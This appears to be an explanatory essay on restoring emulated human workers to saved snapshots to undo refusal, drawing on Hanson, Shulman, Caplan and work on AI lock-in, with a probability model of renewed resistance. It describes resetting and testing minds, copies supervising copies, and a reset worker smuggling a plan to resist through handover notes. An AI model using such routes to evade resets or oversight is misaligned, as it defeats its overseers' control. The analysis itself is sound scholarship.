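# Restoring an emulated worker to a snapshot taken before it resisted

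## Emulated workers, snapshots and restores

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one of a human being. Writers on the future of work have discussed the idea since the 1990s because an emulation would be software, which whoever controls the computer could copy, pause, save, and restart from a saved state. If an emulated worker refused a job, its owner could restore a state saved before it first objected to anything. Whether that would remove the resistance or only postpone it is an open question, as is how much work and learning the owner would lose each time.

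### What an emulation is, and why someone could save it

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could copy the diarist's style and opinions but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for anyone who wants to undo a worker's past, because only an emulation would store that past as a person does, in changes to the brain that affect what she does next.

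The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, gave an early description of an emulated worker, which he called an upload. Its builders would model small units of the brain, such as cells and synapses (the junctions between cells), record each unit's state and connections, and run the model on a computer. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as she understands the language it is written in. He supposes that emulated brains would have extra wiring for cheaply reading out their current state and writing in a new one, so that uploads could be backed up and copied. Copies would be identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differed.

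What exactly would the owner be saving? Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, treat the brain as a physical object whose state changes over time: ion concentrations, receptor densities and so on, across a network of cells. Simulation software advances that state in small jumps, and between jumps the state is well defined and the software can read it out. The scheme fits on one line:

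*next state* = *F*(*current state*, *input*, *random numbers*)

Here *F* stands for the rules of the model, the input is whatever the worker sees and hears, and the random numbers represent biological noise, such as the chance opening of ion channels. A snapshot is a complete copy of the state at one moment. To restore the worker is to stop the running emulation and continue from a snapshot, which erases everything she experienced after it was taken. Computing sources call this rollback. Restoring her resets only the state, and the inputs and random numbers that follow may differ from the first time. If they were the same too, the result would be an exact replay, with the same behaviour.

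Snapshots would need a lot of storage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse brain needs 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, or one to two terabytes in total. At the same rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need one to three petabytes, and a more detailed model would need more. So an owner might well save a worker only at intervals, say daily or weekly, and the interval would set a minimum on how much is lost in a restore.

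### How far brain emulation has come

The largest whole-brain wiring map to date covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to a survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. They describe human-scale computer runs as feasibility tests with estimated wiring. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of their survey, estimates that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

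The nearest thing to a running emulation of an animal is a virtual fly, described in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The company joined a model of about 140,000 neurons to a simulated body, which walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats. Other scientists were unimpressed. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and a rival team got the same sort of body to walk with a model of a worm's nervous system. The most important limitation here is one Eon lists itself, that plasticity and learning are largely missing. If a model has learned nothing since a snapshot was taken, restoring it to that snapshot erases no learning. Restores become a problem only for emulations that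 learn, and none exists at human scale, so the evidence about them has to be indirect.

### A restore, step by step

Hanson's usual example of an emulated worker is a contract lawyer, and the example here is one named Ruth. Her owner saves a snapshot of her on Monday morning, before she starts on a new client's contracts.

Over the next three days Ruth learns which clauses the client always gives up and which it will fight over, and she gets faster at the job. She makes friends with another emulation in the same office. She also learns that the owner runs her for long stretches with hardly a break, and nobody will tell her when that will change. By Wednesday she thinks this is unfair, and that night she decides to stop drafting until her hours improve. On Thursday at ten she declines to draft anything more.

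Resistance covers refusing work, protesting, and organising with other workers against the owner's wishes. Ruth's refusal on Thursday is the mildest kind. The owner halts the program, loads Monday's snapshot and starts it. Unless the owner also saved a copy of Thursday's state, the Ruth who refused no longer exists.

For the Ruth who is now running, it is Monday morning. She has lost her memories of the three days, along with her skill with this client, her friendship, her grievance about the hours, and the resolution she made on Wednesday night. The restore removes both the useful learning and the unwelcome opinion, because they are changes to the same brain over the same three days. Neuroscientists think that memories persist in the connections between cells, and Linssen and Koene point out that if a brain scan missed some connections, the resulting emulation could show retrograde amnesia,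 the loss of memories from before an injury. A restored worker would have the same symptom, but with an unusually sharp cutoff, since she would remember everything up to Monday morning and nothing after it.

Hanson compares this kind of loss to being too drunk to remember a party. That seems about right for an idle evening, but it fits less well when the lost time includes three days of training and a considered decision.

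The restore also removes Ruth's tiredness. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines owners saving workers at their freshest and starting every task from that state. If exhaustion was part of why Ruth refused, the restore treats that part of the cause until she gets tired again.

The restored Ruth keeps everything that was in the snapshot, including her childhood, her legal training, her temper, and her views on how employers ought to treat people. Shulman writes that any copy made from a saved version starts out with that version's "motives, loyalties, and dispositions", though experience may change them later. A disposition is a lasting tendency to respond in a certain way to certain conditions, and it can be present before it has ever shown itself. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that genetically identical flies differ in whether they tend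 to turn left or right, and that each fly keeps its bias for days. A fly has this bias even when it isn't moving, so a snapshot taken then would include it. Similarly, on Monday morning, before she had worked any such hours, Ruth may already have been disposed to refuse them.

Restoring Ruth does not reset the world outside the emulation either. Her drafts are still on the client's server, and her friend remembers her. It is Thursday in the office, and somebody has to explain the missing days to Ruth or hide them from her.

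Choosing the snapshot is also difficult in practice, because the owner sees Ruth refuse at ten on Thursday but does not see when her objection began. If the owner had saved her every evening, Wednesday's snapshot would keep nearly all of her training, but she might already have decided to refuse by then. An earlier snapshot is more likely to predate the grievance, but restoring it loses more of her training.

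### Other things an owner might do to her

People sometimes confuse restoring an unwilling emulation to an earlier snapshot with other ways of dealing with it, but evidence for one method is often not evidence for another.

The owner might prefer to delete selected memories, so that Ruth forgot the hours she worked but kept what she knew about the client. Somebody would have to find out which changes in her brain hold which memory. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work on mice in which stimulating particular cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, reproduced the activity of natural fear recall, so the idea of locating a memory is not absurd. But they also say that inferring what a circuit does from its structure is an unsolved problem. Ruth learned the contracts during the same long afternoons that led to her complaint, so it is doubtful that her memories of the hours are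 held in a separate set of connections that could be removed.

A more ambitious approach would be to edit Ruth's motives so that she remembers the hours but does not mind them. Shulman discusses altering the emulation software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but occasionally to raise productivity. Hanson raises the possibility of combining crude modifications of this sort with reruns from an identical starting point, though he does not advocate it. Restoring the snapshot would let the experimenter undo a failed edit and try another. Any lasting change in what the worker wants would come from the edit, because a restore alone returns her to the Monday state unchanged.

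Finally, the owner could replace Ruth with an emulation of a different lawyer. The replacement would know as little about the client as the restored Ruth, so both options lose about the same amount of training. But the owner would be taking a chance on the replacement's character, which might be more or less patient than Ruth's, whereas the restored Ruth is the same person who refused on Thursday, without her last three days of experience.

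Restoring a snapshot has one major advantage for the owner over memory surgery and motive editing. As Hanson's comparison with porting implies, the owner can save and reload a brain without understanding it, so no one has to know how it encodes a grievance. Without that understanding, though, the owner can control what is erased and what is kept only by choosing the snapshot's date.

### Three things "it worked" could mean

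On Thursday afternoon the owner looks in, finds Ruth drafting contracts, and announces that the restore worked. What has the owner claimed?

Restoring Ruth, an emulated worker, to a snapshot taken before she resisted may show only that her refusal has ended. That is close to trivial, because the Ruth who was refusing is no longer running. Switching off the computer would also have ended the refusal, but the restore leaves a worker who is willing for the time being.

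The owner may instead be predicting that the refusal will not recur. That prediction can be checked only if it specifies a period and a set of conditions. If Ruth is still working on Friday, that is weak evidence, because she took three days to refuse the last time. If she is still working a year later but the owner has shortened her hours, the shorter hours may be the reason. A fair test would keep the job and hours the same, run well past the third day, and preferably be repeated, since small chance events during the week could affect whether she refuses.

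Or the claim could be that Ruth no longer has the tendency to refuse. If she had it on Monday, this is false, because the snapshot contained it and the restore put it back. But suppose she would have put up with the hours on Monday, and her new friend persuaded her on Wednesday that emulated workers are owed some rest. Then the restore did remove the tendency, though she is as open to persuasion as she was before, and her friend is still in the office and could persuade her again.

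Either of these claims can be true without the other. Ruth may never refuse again if her owner restores her and then improves her hours, even though she would still refuse the old hours. If the owner somehow stopped her from objecting to long hours, she might still refuse over something else.

They also need different evidence. By definition, a restore ends the refusal under way. Whether refusal returns is partly a question of probability and partly one of what people do when they face the same choice again without remembering the last time. Studies of people with amnesia have some bearing on whether a tendency can outlast the memory of what provoked it. The owner's costs have closer parallels in computing, where engineers have long experience of rolling programs back, and in workplaces that lost the people who knew how to do the job.

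## What writers on emulated labour have argued

Several writers on emulated labour describe workers returning to earlier states and give reasons why this would or wouldn't be worthwhile, although the literature is mostly about other subjects, such as wages or how an institution could keep its goals for a million years.

### Reruns, selection and revolt

In his 1994 essay, Hanson mentions reruns in an argument about how the values of emulated workers would change over time. Copying makes labour plentiful, so wages fall. Some capable people would agree to be copied even at low wages, and investors would seek out those with "the most extreme and pliable values", since their copies would be most likely to repay the loans that created them. After enough rounds of copying, most workers could descend from the few people who minded least, even if no one had altered a mind.

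Reruns would speed up the process if someone combined them with crude modifications, which Hanson says include torture. Every run would begin from the same state, so an experimenter could compare treatments much more cleanly than with ordinary people. Hanson also points out that torturing an emulation need not leave physical evidence. Restoring the snapshot would also erase the victim's memory of the torture.

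He suspects that nobody would need such methods, because ordinary human values are already varied and flexible enough. His evidence is that identical twins who live together differ more from each other than twins who grow up apart. He infers that a worker with a million copies would try hard to be different from them. If he is right, this is a problem for an owner who relies on snapshots, because a copy's values a month later would depend on the company she keeps as well as the state she started from.

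In an email debate published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), the bioethicist James Hughes objected to Hanson's scenario, asking whether selection would eliminate the workers who might want unions or minimum wage laws and leave only those willing to work for subsistence. Hanson replied that he was forecasting this outcome, not recommending it, and that only severe limits on copying could prevent it. An owner in that world would avoid most organisers by never copying them, and would use restores only for those who were copied anyway.

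In the 1994 essay, Hanson also argues against owning emulations at all. He observes that short people could coordinate to kill all the tall people, but don't, because they have close friends who are tall and because nobody knows which group would be next. He argues that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and counts slaves among the sharply separated classes that have rebelled. He concludes that treating emulations as property might be especially unwise, and that the safest course is to let them live, work and trade among everyone else.

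Hanson does not discuss whether owning emulated workers would be workable if the owner could restore those who rebel. Restoring would help against a single worker like Ruth, the contract lawyer who refused on Thursday. But on Hanson's account people rebel because of their position in society, and a restored worker wakes up in the same position. The owner also needs control of the computers to restore anyone, and a successful revolt would end that control.

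### Workers who agree to short lives

Shulman suggests that an owner could start every task from a worker's freshest state, because people's output varies so much with tiredness, distraction and boredom. When a copy finished a short task, the owner would delete it and give its computing power to a fresh one. Shulman guesses that this might increase output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so.

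For longer jobs, the owner needs to take a new snapshot after the worker has learned whatever the job requires. Copies made from that snapshot then do the job in short pieces. The new snapshot preserves what the worker learned, but it would also preserve any grievance that developed during the training. If Ruth knows the client's contracts well by Wednesday and decides that day that her hours are unfair, a snapshot taken then would preserve both.

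Shulman's second use for saved states is to keep workers loyal. The owner can learn a snapshot's motives by giving copies psychological tests, putting them in staged situations, and observing the software directly. The owner then deletes each working copy after a short period, before it has much time to change, and replaces it with a fresh one from the same saved state. Shulman thinks a government could staff an entire army or police force this way without its members drifting from their original views. He also imagines treaty inspectors who return to a saved state after each visit, so that the country they inspected need not worry about what they learned.

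The workers Shulman describes consent to all this. They belong to what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Some might not regard deletion as death if a recent copy carried on, while others might accept it as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for her country. He says workers who cared mainly about themselves "would prefer to escape".

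### If the workers have not agreed

More of this still works on someone like Ruth, who has agreed to nothing, than one might expect. A copy still starts with the snapshot's motives, and a short run still leaves little time for new ones to form. If Ruth is content on Monday and would refuse only after three days of long hours, an owner who restored her to Monday's snapshot every two days might never see her refuse. She would not have to consent, or even know. But she could never build on more than two days' experience of the client.

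But Shulman's method only keeps a loyal worker loyal, so the owner has to start with a snapshot of someone willing to do the work on the terms offered. If Monday's Ruth would object to the restores as soon as she heard about them, so would every fresh copy, and the owner would have to keep the news from all of them indefinitely. Testing also gets harder, because a worker who wants to escape has a reason to hide it. And copies of one worker share her weaknesses, so an argument that persuades one of them to stop work may well persuade the others.

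In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), a blog post replying to Shulman, Hanson observes that emulations could accept the terms of their lives before anyone copied them. A worker might agree, for example, to start with certain resources and to end when she could no longer pay her own running costs.

Suppose Ruth agreed to be restored before Monday's snapshot was taken, then changed her mind on Wednesday. Each restore to that snapshot would erase her change of mind and bring back her agreement, which she would remember giving. Her continued consent would then be poor evidence that she would have kept consenting if the owner had left her running.

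### What short-lived copies fail to learn

Hanson's main objection to Shulman is that what copies of a worker learn may be hard to merge into a single mind. In a firm with one central worker, where everyone else is a brief copy of her, the copies adapt to the different tasks they take on. The firm can keep one worker who is reasonably good at everything, or let specialists live on and diverge. Hanson thinks the generalist may be much worse at each task than the best specialist, and that a firm of brief copies may innovate far less.

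Hanson also doubts that an owner could keep a worker's values fixed while its skills develop. He reads Shulman as picturing a mind's values as something like a small file, which costs almost nothing to store and copy. Hanson replies that it is far from obvious that values in a large mind can be separated from everything else in it. When parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may shift along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive. If so, the owner could not be sure that Ruth would keep Monday's attitude to the hours after gaining a month's experience of the client.

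Making workers more loyal to begin with might also have drawbacks. Hanson argues that evolution and culture have been fitting people into loyal teams for a very long time, so pushing further would probably make workers worse in other ways, perhaps less mentally agile. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of Shulman's gains more cheaply.

Hanson grants that it would often be efficient to staff some range of tasks entirely with copies of one intensely trained emulation. Both writers therefore expect firms to start many workers from a single trained snapshot. They disagree about how long those workers should run afterwards and how much they should be allowed to diverge.

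### A plan left in the library

A thought experiment from 2011 describes an extreme form of resetting. Someone uploads an ethical scientist, a sort of Gandhi and Einstein combined, and runs her at enormous speed to take over the world and make it safe. She returns to her original state after every subjective hour, to keep power or isolation from changing her character. For tasks that take longer than an hour, she can leave her restored self a virtual book or library, but nothing more elaborate.

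Such a library is an example of handover notes, which are left for the restored worker so that she can continue work she no longer remembers. An hour is not long to read the notes, think and add to them, and there is more to read as the work goes on. A more interesting objection is that she might come to dislike the resets and use the library to pass on a plan for ending them.

No single version of the emulated worker would have to complete a plan to resist. One might leave a hint in a footnote, and another, many resets later, might notice it and add a detail. The decision to resist could build up on paper over a hundred one-hour lifetimes, even though no version of her would remember making it. The reset controls only her starting state, but whether she accepts the next one also depends on what she finds when she wakes up. Even if she was almost certain to accept the first reset, she might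 refuse the ten-thousandth, because earlier versions of her will have changed what she reads.

The obvious defence is to choose a worker who is willing to be reset and will stay willing for at least an hour. People with stable, thoughtful characters probably seldom change their values in an ordinary hour, but in this one the worker might read messages from thousands of her former selves, who know exactly what would persuade her.

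The owner could censor the library, but the censor would need to understand the research well enough to notice a plan in it. Ruth's notes on which clauses a client gives up would be much easier to check. Another suggestion is to lengthen the interval to a week, which would give the scientist more time to write down everything important, but also more time to change her mind.

### Resetting some workers and watching the rest

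*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, discusses resets at greater length. It asks whether an institution run by artificial minds could pursue the same goals for millions of years. The three writers focus mainly on AI systems designed from scratch, though they think much of the discussion could apply to modified brain emulations. They consider unmodified emulations less suitable because copies of a person might come into conflict, each wanting its own happiness, and because human values drift more than necessary.

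They attribute the drift to ageing, social pressure, new information or arguments, and physical conditions such as hunger. Ruth experienced at least one of these that week, when she learned how long the owner was running her, and her new friend may have introduced another.

One of their main tools is to return a system often to a thoroughly tested state. This gives it less time to stray and means that testing has to cover only short stretches of experience. But they admit that constantly resetting every system "isn't compatible with acting competently in the world". A system has to learn facts and adjust its habits to do its job, and it is hard to be confident that none of this learning will affect its values. Some workers therefore have to keep running, and the institution needs another way to control them.

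One proposal is for less experienced copies to supervise more experienced ones. In the example given, a researcher thinks about a topic for a long time, and copies who have spent much less time on it have to approve every new insight or design. The supervisors could not always tell whether a decision was the best one, but they could veto anything catastrophic.

The institution would also keep testing workers as they learned. Testers would stage situations, including emergencies, in which the worker could not tell whether she was being tested. If a few testers suspected that something had corrupted both the worker and the other testers, they could reset all of them. For an emulated person, the authors imagine thousands of conversations with separate copies, some drugged or under stress, and some simulations lasting years.

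In Ruth's office, this would mean starting a second copy from Monday's snapshot to check Wednesday's work. Monday's Ruth, a competent lawyer, could probably spot a contract that Wednesday's Ruth had sabotaged. It is less clear that she would report a colleague for complaining about the hours, especially if that colleague was a later version of herself. To judge whether the complaint was reasonable, she would have to hear it, and would then learn about the hours herself. *AGI and Lock-in* does recognise that testers may change their minds when they encounter whatever changed the worker's.

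Some drift is random, and the authors would deal with it by having many slightly different copies vote. Voting does not help if the same information changes nearly every copy in the same way, so for those cases they suggest that a cautious institution keep its systems away from the information altogether. That might work for an unsettling philosophical argument, but it is hard to see how Ruth's owner could keep her from finding out that she runs for long hours, short of falsifying her clock.

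The authors also say that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems. They discuss the methods anyway, partly to understand what unscrupulous people could do.

### Would owners choose workers who never refuse?

Hanson returned to the subject in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), "em" being his word for an emulation. His colleague Bryan Caplan, also an economist, reviewed it on the website Econlib in June 2016 and asked why owners would copy anyone difficult. If only a tiny, hand-picked group of people were going to supply all the workers, Caplan thought, owners would pick the most "robot-like" of them, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. That July Caplan set out the reasoning in five steps:

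1. Most people would not regard emulations as human, and the law would follow them.
2. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and what conditions the copies met, and slavery would be one of the options.
3. Apart from morality and law, an owner's only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is imperfect information about what she can do, especially if the owner can choose docile personalities.
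4. Copying supplies that information. The owner makes a few dozen copies, gives them life-or-death incentives, sees what they achieve, and then threatens every later copy with pain if she falls short.
5. Nothing would loosen this control later, since kinder treatment would cost more and more as the economy grew. Workers bred for docility, like farm animals, would give their owners little reason to fear organised rebellion.

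Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so this future does not trouble him.

If he is right, owners would rarely need to restore a worker for resisting, because they would have avoided most resistance by choosing whom to copy, and threats would deal with much of the rest. In a later Econlib post he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because the owner need not spend resources frightening them. The same reasoning applies to restores. Each one loses the owner some work, so a worker who never needs one is worth more than an equally able worker who does.

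To recognise such a worker in advance, an owner could adapt Caplan's trial copies, which show what a worker can achieve under threat, to look for resistance. The owner could run dozens of copies of Ruth on the intended hours and count refusals. If the trials lasted only two days, she would pass every time. The owner would also have to test her with her future colleagues and clients, because her new friend might affect whether she refuses.

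Hanson objects that docility would cost too much. In *The Future of Slavery* (2016), a blog post summarising the economics of slavery, he describes four ways to divide control over a worker's pain, actions and income. Under full control, the owner dictates her actions and enforces them with pain, as on a plantation or in a mine. Under mixed control, she decides many of the details, seldom suffers pain, and keeps some of what she earns. In one of the other two arrangements, she owes a debt but mostly chooses her own job and home; in the other, she and her associates buy her rights back. Slave owners used mixed control more for complex jobs, where the results depended on the worker's attention and judgement, and for slaves with good opportunities for sabotage or escape. Hanson expects full control to suit some emulated jobs, but he expects most to be too complex for it.

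Robin Hanson found no data on whether buyers of slaves valued docility. He does report that in the American South a guarantee that a slave would not run away raised the price, which seems to be similar evidence. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, complained that Hanson's review of the history was too quick and that some of its statements are wrong.

Hanson answers more fully in *Oarsman Pay Parable*, a story about rowers. If a boss can see each oarsman, he can whip whoever slacks. If he can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish the whole crew. If he learns only when the ship arrived, weather and luck affect the result so much that even savage punishments do little to encourage effort. The worker also knows things the boss doesn't, and he has to leave her some slack or reward if he wants her to use that knowledge well. In complex work, an angry employee can do damage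 that nobody traces to her.

Hanson agrees that owners would know a great deal about the permanent tendencies of a worker with many copies, but they would know less about what one copy had learned on the job, or whether she was responding well to the problem in front of her. This matters for restores because an owner can respond only to resistance that somebody notices. Ruth announced her refusal. If she had stayed at her desk and drafted slightly worse contracts, the owner might not have known there was anything to undo.

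Caplan does not accept that complex work protects workers. In a second Econlib post he points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of death, could not leave, and produced a bomb quickly. Hanson had cited research in which threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical labour, and Caplan fairly objects that it mostly covers people who are free to quit. But the scientists are a single case, as he acknowledges, and they kept their memories. Their example shows that frightened people can do difficult work, but not that people can do it while repeatedly losing what they have learned.

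### How much a restore would erase

One of Caplan's readers on Econlib wondered why anyone would leave an emulation running between tasks when they could switch on a chef, ask for a recipe, and switch the chef off again. Hanson answered that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. A chef who only invents recipes may lose little by starting afresh each time, but one who has spent a year finding out which fishmonger is reliable loses a good deal. Ruth's knowledge of her client is of the same kind.

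In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, Hanson says that most emulations would be short-lived "spurs", copies that last a few hours and then end or retire. Restoring a spur to its starting point would lose at most a few hours' work, and the owner would soon have ended or retired it anyway. Restoring a longer-lived worker would lose more, because it would have accumulated experience.

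Restorations could be very expensive if the workers ran fast. Hanson's typical emulation runs at a thousand times human speed, so it gains nearly three years of experience in one day of outside time. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's July post, noted that a human owner who checked on such workers once a day would supervise them about as closely as anyone supervised sailors on the longest voyages a few centuries ago.

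In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time, so the owner would have hundreds of thousands of snapshots from that one day. But if the owner could not tell when the worker turned against the job, the only safe snapshot might be the one from the previous day's inspection, and restoring it would erase nearly three years of her work.

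## A probability model of renewed resistance and lost work

How often an owner would have to restore a worker depends on how soon the worker resists again after each restore. No one has data on this, but a small probability model can show which facts about a worker would matter. The numbers for Ruth are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The model counts time in shifts, where a shift is one working day as the emulation experiences it, and the only resistance it considers is a refusal to work.

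### Repeating the week exactly

Suppose the owner restores Ruth to Monday morning and repeats the week exactly. The same contracts arrive at the same moments, her friend makes the same remarks, and the software draws the same random numbers. Since Ruth also starts from the same state, she refuses again on Thursday at ten, however many times the owner replays the week. Each exact replay postpones the refusal by three days but cannot prevent it.

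Programmers find exact replay useful for this reason. The rr project built a tool that records a program as it runs, so that a programmer who has caught a failure once can replay it until she understands it. Ruth's owner could replay a recording of her week, stopping it on Tuesday night and then on Wednesday night, to find out when her objection formed. But asking Ruth about her hours would be a new input and would end the replay, so the owner would have to ask a spare copy.

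Exact replay takes care. *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) describes BioDynaMo, biological simulation software in which only two ways of running a model give identical results every time. The other parallel modes give results that match only statistically, mainly because the simulated agents update in a different order and so draw different random numbers. Software updates can also prevent exact replay. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) reports that after developers changed how a brain simulator builds its networks, the same random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random numbers) produced a different network. Small differences can also grow. *Asynchronous Rate Chaos in Spiking Neuronal Circuits* cites evidence that misplacing a single spike, one electrical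 pulse from one neuron, markedly changes the timing of later spikes in a cortical network.

So a restored Ruth would normally live through a slightly different week. She might still make the same decision, since different spikes could bring her to the same conclusion at half past ten instead of ten. How much people's choices vary in nearly identical circumstances is an empirical question. But her refusal is no longer certain, so the owner has to consider how probable it is.

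### What a restore resets

The useful quantity here is the hazard of resistance, the chance that a worker who has not yet resisted does so in the next short stretch of time. It may depend on *t*, the number of shifts since the snapshot, and on *c*, her conditions, which include her hours, her colleagues and what the manager tells her:

*hazard* = *h*(*t*, *c*)

Ruth's disposition is the whole rule *h*, which gives how likely she would be to refuse after any number of shifts under any conditions, including conditions she never meets. Restoring her resets *t* to zero but leaves *h* unchanged, and *c* changes only if the owner changes something in the office. Whether restoring her helps therefore depends on how the hazard varies with *t*.

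If the hazard is 2% in every shift, however long she has been at work, the chance that she gets through 50 shifts without refusing is 0.98 to the power of 50, about 36%, so the chance of at least one refusal is about 64%. Restoring her every ten shifts, or even every night, does not lower this, because her chance of refusing on the next shift is 2% with or without a restore. A worker might have a constant hazard if her only objection to the job were to a client who, one day in fifty, asks her to hide something in a contract. Eliazar and Reuveni (2020), in *Mean-performance of sharp restart I*, show that a constant hazard is the only kind for which the average wait for an event is the same whatever the interval between restarts.

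Now suppose the hazard is 0.001 times the number of shifts since the snapshot, so that it reaches 1% at shift 10 and 5% at shift 50. Long hours that wear her down might produce a hazard like this. The chance of no refusal is e^(−*A*), where *A* is the total hazard over the whole stretch. Because the hazard rises in a straight line from zero, *A* over 50 shifts is the area of a triangle, ½ × 50 × 0.05 = 1.25. That gives a 29% chance of no refusal and a 71% chance of at least one. If the owner restores her every ten shifts, *A* is the area of five smaller triangles, 5 × ½ × 10 × 0.01 = 0.25, and the chance of a refusal falls to 22%. The average wait for a refusal rises from about 40 shifts to about 200.

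Even in this case, the one an owner would hope for, restoring Ruth only delays a refusal. Over 500 shifts on the same schedule, the chance of at least one refusal is about 92%. The owner also has to return to the same early snapshot every time, so Ruth never gets more than ten shifts' experience of the client. Suppose the owner instead saves a new snapshot every ten shifts, to keep what she has learned, and always restores the newest. If her hazard comes from accumulated tiredness and annoyance, the new snapshots contain those too, and the chance of a refusal stays at 71%.

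Some workers find a job hardest at the beginning. Suppose such a worker's hazard of refusing after *t* shifts is 0.1/(1 + *t*), which falls from 10% a shift at the start to 1% after nine shifts and about 0.2% after fifty. If the owner leaves her alone, she has a 33% chance of refusing within 50 shifts. Restoring her every ten shifts raises it to 70%, because each restoration returns her to the early shifts, when she is most likely to refuse.

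| Restore to the original snapshot | Constant hazard | Rising hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 64% | 71% | 33% |
| Every 25 shifts | 64% | 46% | 48% |
| Every 10 shifts | 64% | 22% | 70% |
| Every 5 shifts | 64% | 12% | 83% |

The percentages are the chances of at least one refusal in 50 shifts. The pattern does not depend on these particular numbers. Eliazar and Reuveni's *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart* (2020) covers what happens when a task that takes a random time to finish, such as a computer search or an animal's hunt for food, is restarted on a fixed timer. Each restart repeats the first stretch of the hazard curve, up to the timer's limit. If the hazard always rises, the repeated stretch is lower than what would have followed, so the task finishes later on average. If it always falls, the repeated stretch is higher and the task finishes sooner. People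 who restart a search usually want it to finish, but Ruth's owner wants to prevent a refusal, so restarts help the owner if the hazard rises and work against the owner if it falls.

A hazard can also rise and then fall. Perhaps Ruth's annoyance builds for a few weeks and then she gets used to the hours. The paper on average waits includes a hazard of this shape. If the hazard peaks at shift 30, at about 3% a shift, Eliazar and Reuveni's formula gives an average wait of 47 shifts with no restores. Restoring her every 15 shifts lengthens the wait to 70, since she never reaches the worst stretch. Restoring her every 60 shifts shortens it to 42, because she repeatedly goes through the worst stretch and gets less of the calm that follows. An owner who had seen frequent restores delay resistance could therefore shorten the wait by restoring her less often.

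These calculations assume that the hazard depends only on how many shifts Ruth remembers working. Suppose instead that her friend in the office gets angrier about the hours with every shift and urges her to refuse, so that the hazard is 0.001 times the number of shifts the friend has worked. Restoring Ruth every ten shifts then leaves the chance of a refusal at 71%, because each restored Ruth meets a friend who has worked ten more shifts and is angrier. To lower that chance, the owner would have to restore the friend as well.

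An owner who relies on records of past workers could also easily misjudge how the hazard changes over time. Suppose half of the workers refuse at a rate of 4% a shift and the other half never refuse. Each worker's hazard is constant, but the rate among those who have not yet refused falls from 2% on the first shift to about 0.5% after fifty, because most of the refusers have already left the group. The owner might conclude that workers settle in and that restoring them is harmful, when restoring them would not change either group's rate. Running many copies of Ruth from one snapshot would avoid this mistake, because they all start with the same disposition.

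### Trying again with something changed

Restores also let an owner retry. Video-game players do this when they save before betting at a casino table and reload every time they lose. Some game designers prevent this by fixing the random numbers in advance, so that a losing bet loses again after each reload and the player has to do something different. Ruth's owner can also change what they do after each restore.

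Say the owner restores Ruth after each refusal and tries a new approach, such as a kinder manager, a bonus, or a story about an emergency. If each approach has a 5% chance of winning her agreement, independently of the others, the chance that 50 in a row fail is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. The owner therefore has about a 92% chance of getting at least one agreement in 50 tries, and needs 20 tries on average to get the first. Ruth will remember only the try that succeeded, so as far as she knows, the owner asked once and she agreed.

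The owner has changed Ruth's mind in one sense, since this Ruth has agreed. But every try began from the same snapshot, and another new approach tried on that snapshot would again have a 5% chance of success. The owner has run Ruth's week in different ways until she complied, then discarded the runs in which she didn't. Ruth's disposition on Monday morning is the same as it was before the first try.

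The owner has learned something from this success, though perhaps less than it seems. The bonus will probably work again if Ruth agreed because she wanted it, but it will probably fail if she would have turned it down nineteen times out of twenty and happened to be in a good mood. The owner can find out which is true by restoring her and repeating the successful approach with fresh random numbers. Replaying the successful run exactly wouldn't help, because Ruth would agree every time but would also draft the same contracts. A new contract would change her input, so her agreement would no longer be guaranteed.

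A more practical idea is to save a new snapshot just after Ruth says yes. She would then remember agreeing, and people often feel bound by what they have agreed to. But she would still have to work the hours, and if her hazard stayed at 2% a shift, she would have the same 64% chance of refusing at some point in the next 50 shifts.

The 92% figure also depends heavily on the tries being independent, which is unlikely when all 50 are made on the same person. Suppose there is an even chance that Ruth objects on principle and no approach will work, and an even chance that she is persuadable and each approach works 10% of the time. The average success rate per try is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success in 50 tries drops to about 50%, and more tries hardly raise it. After a few dozen failures, the owner should suspect that Ruth objects on principle.

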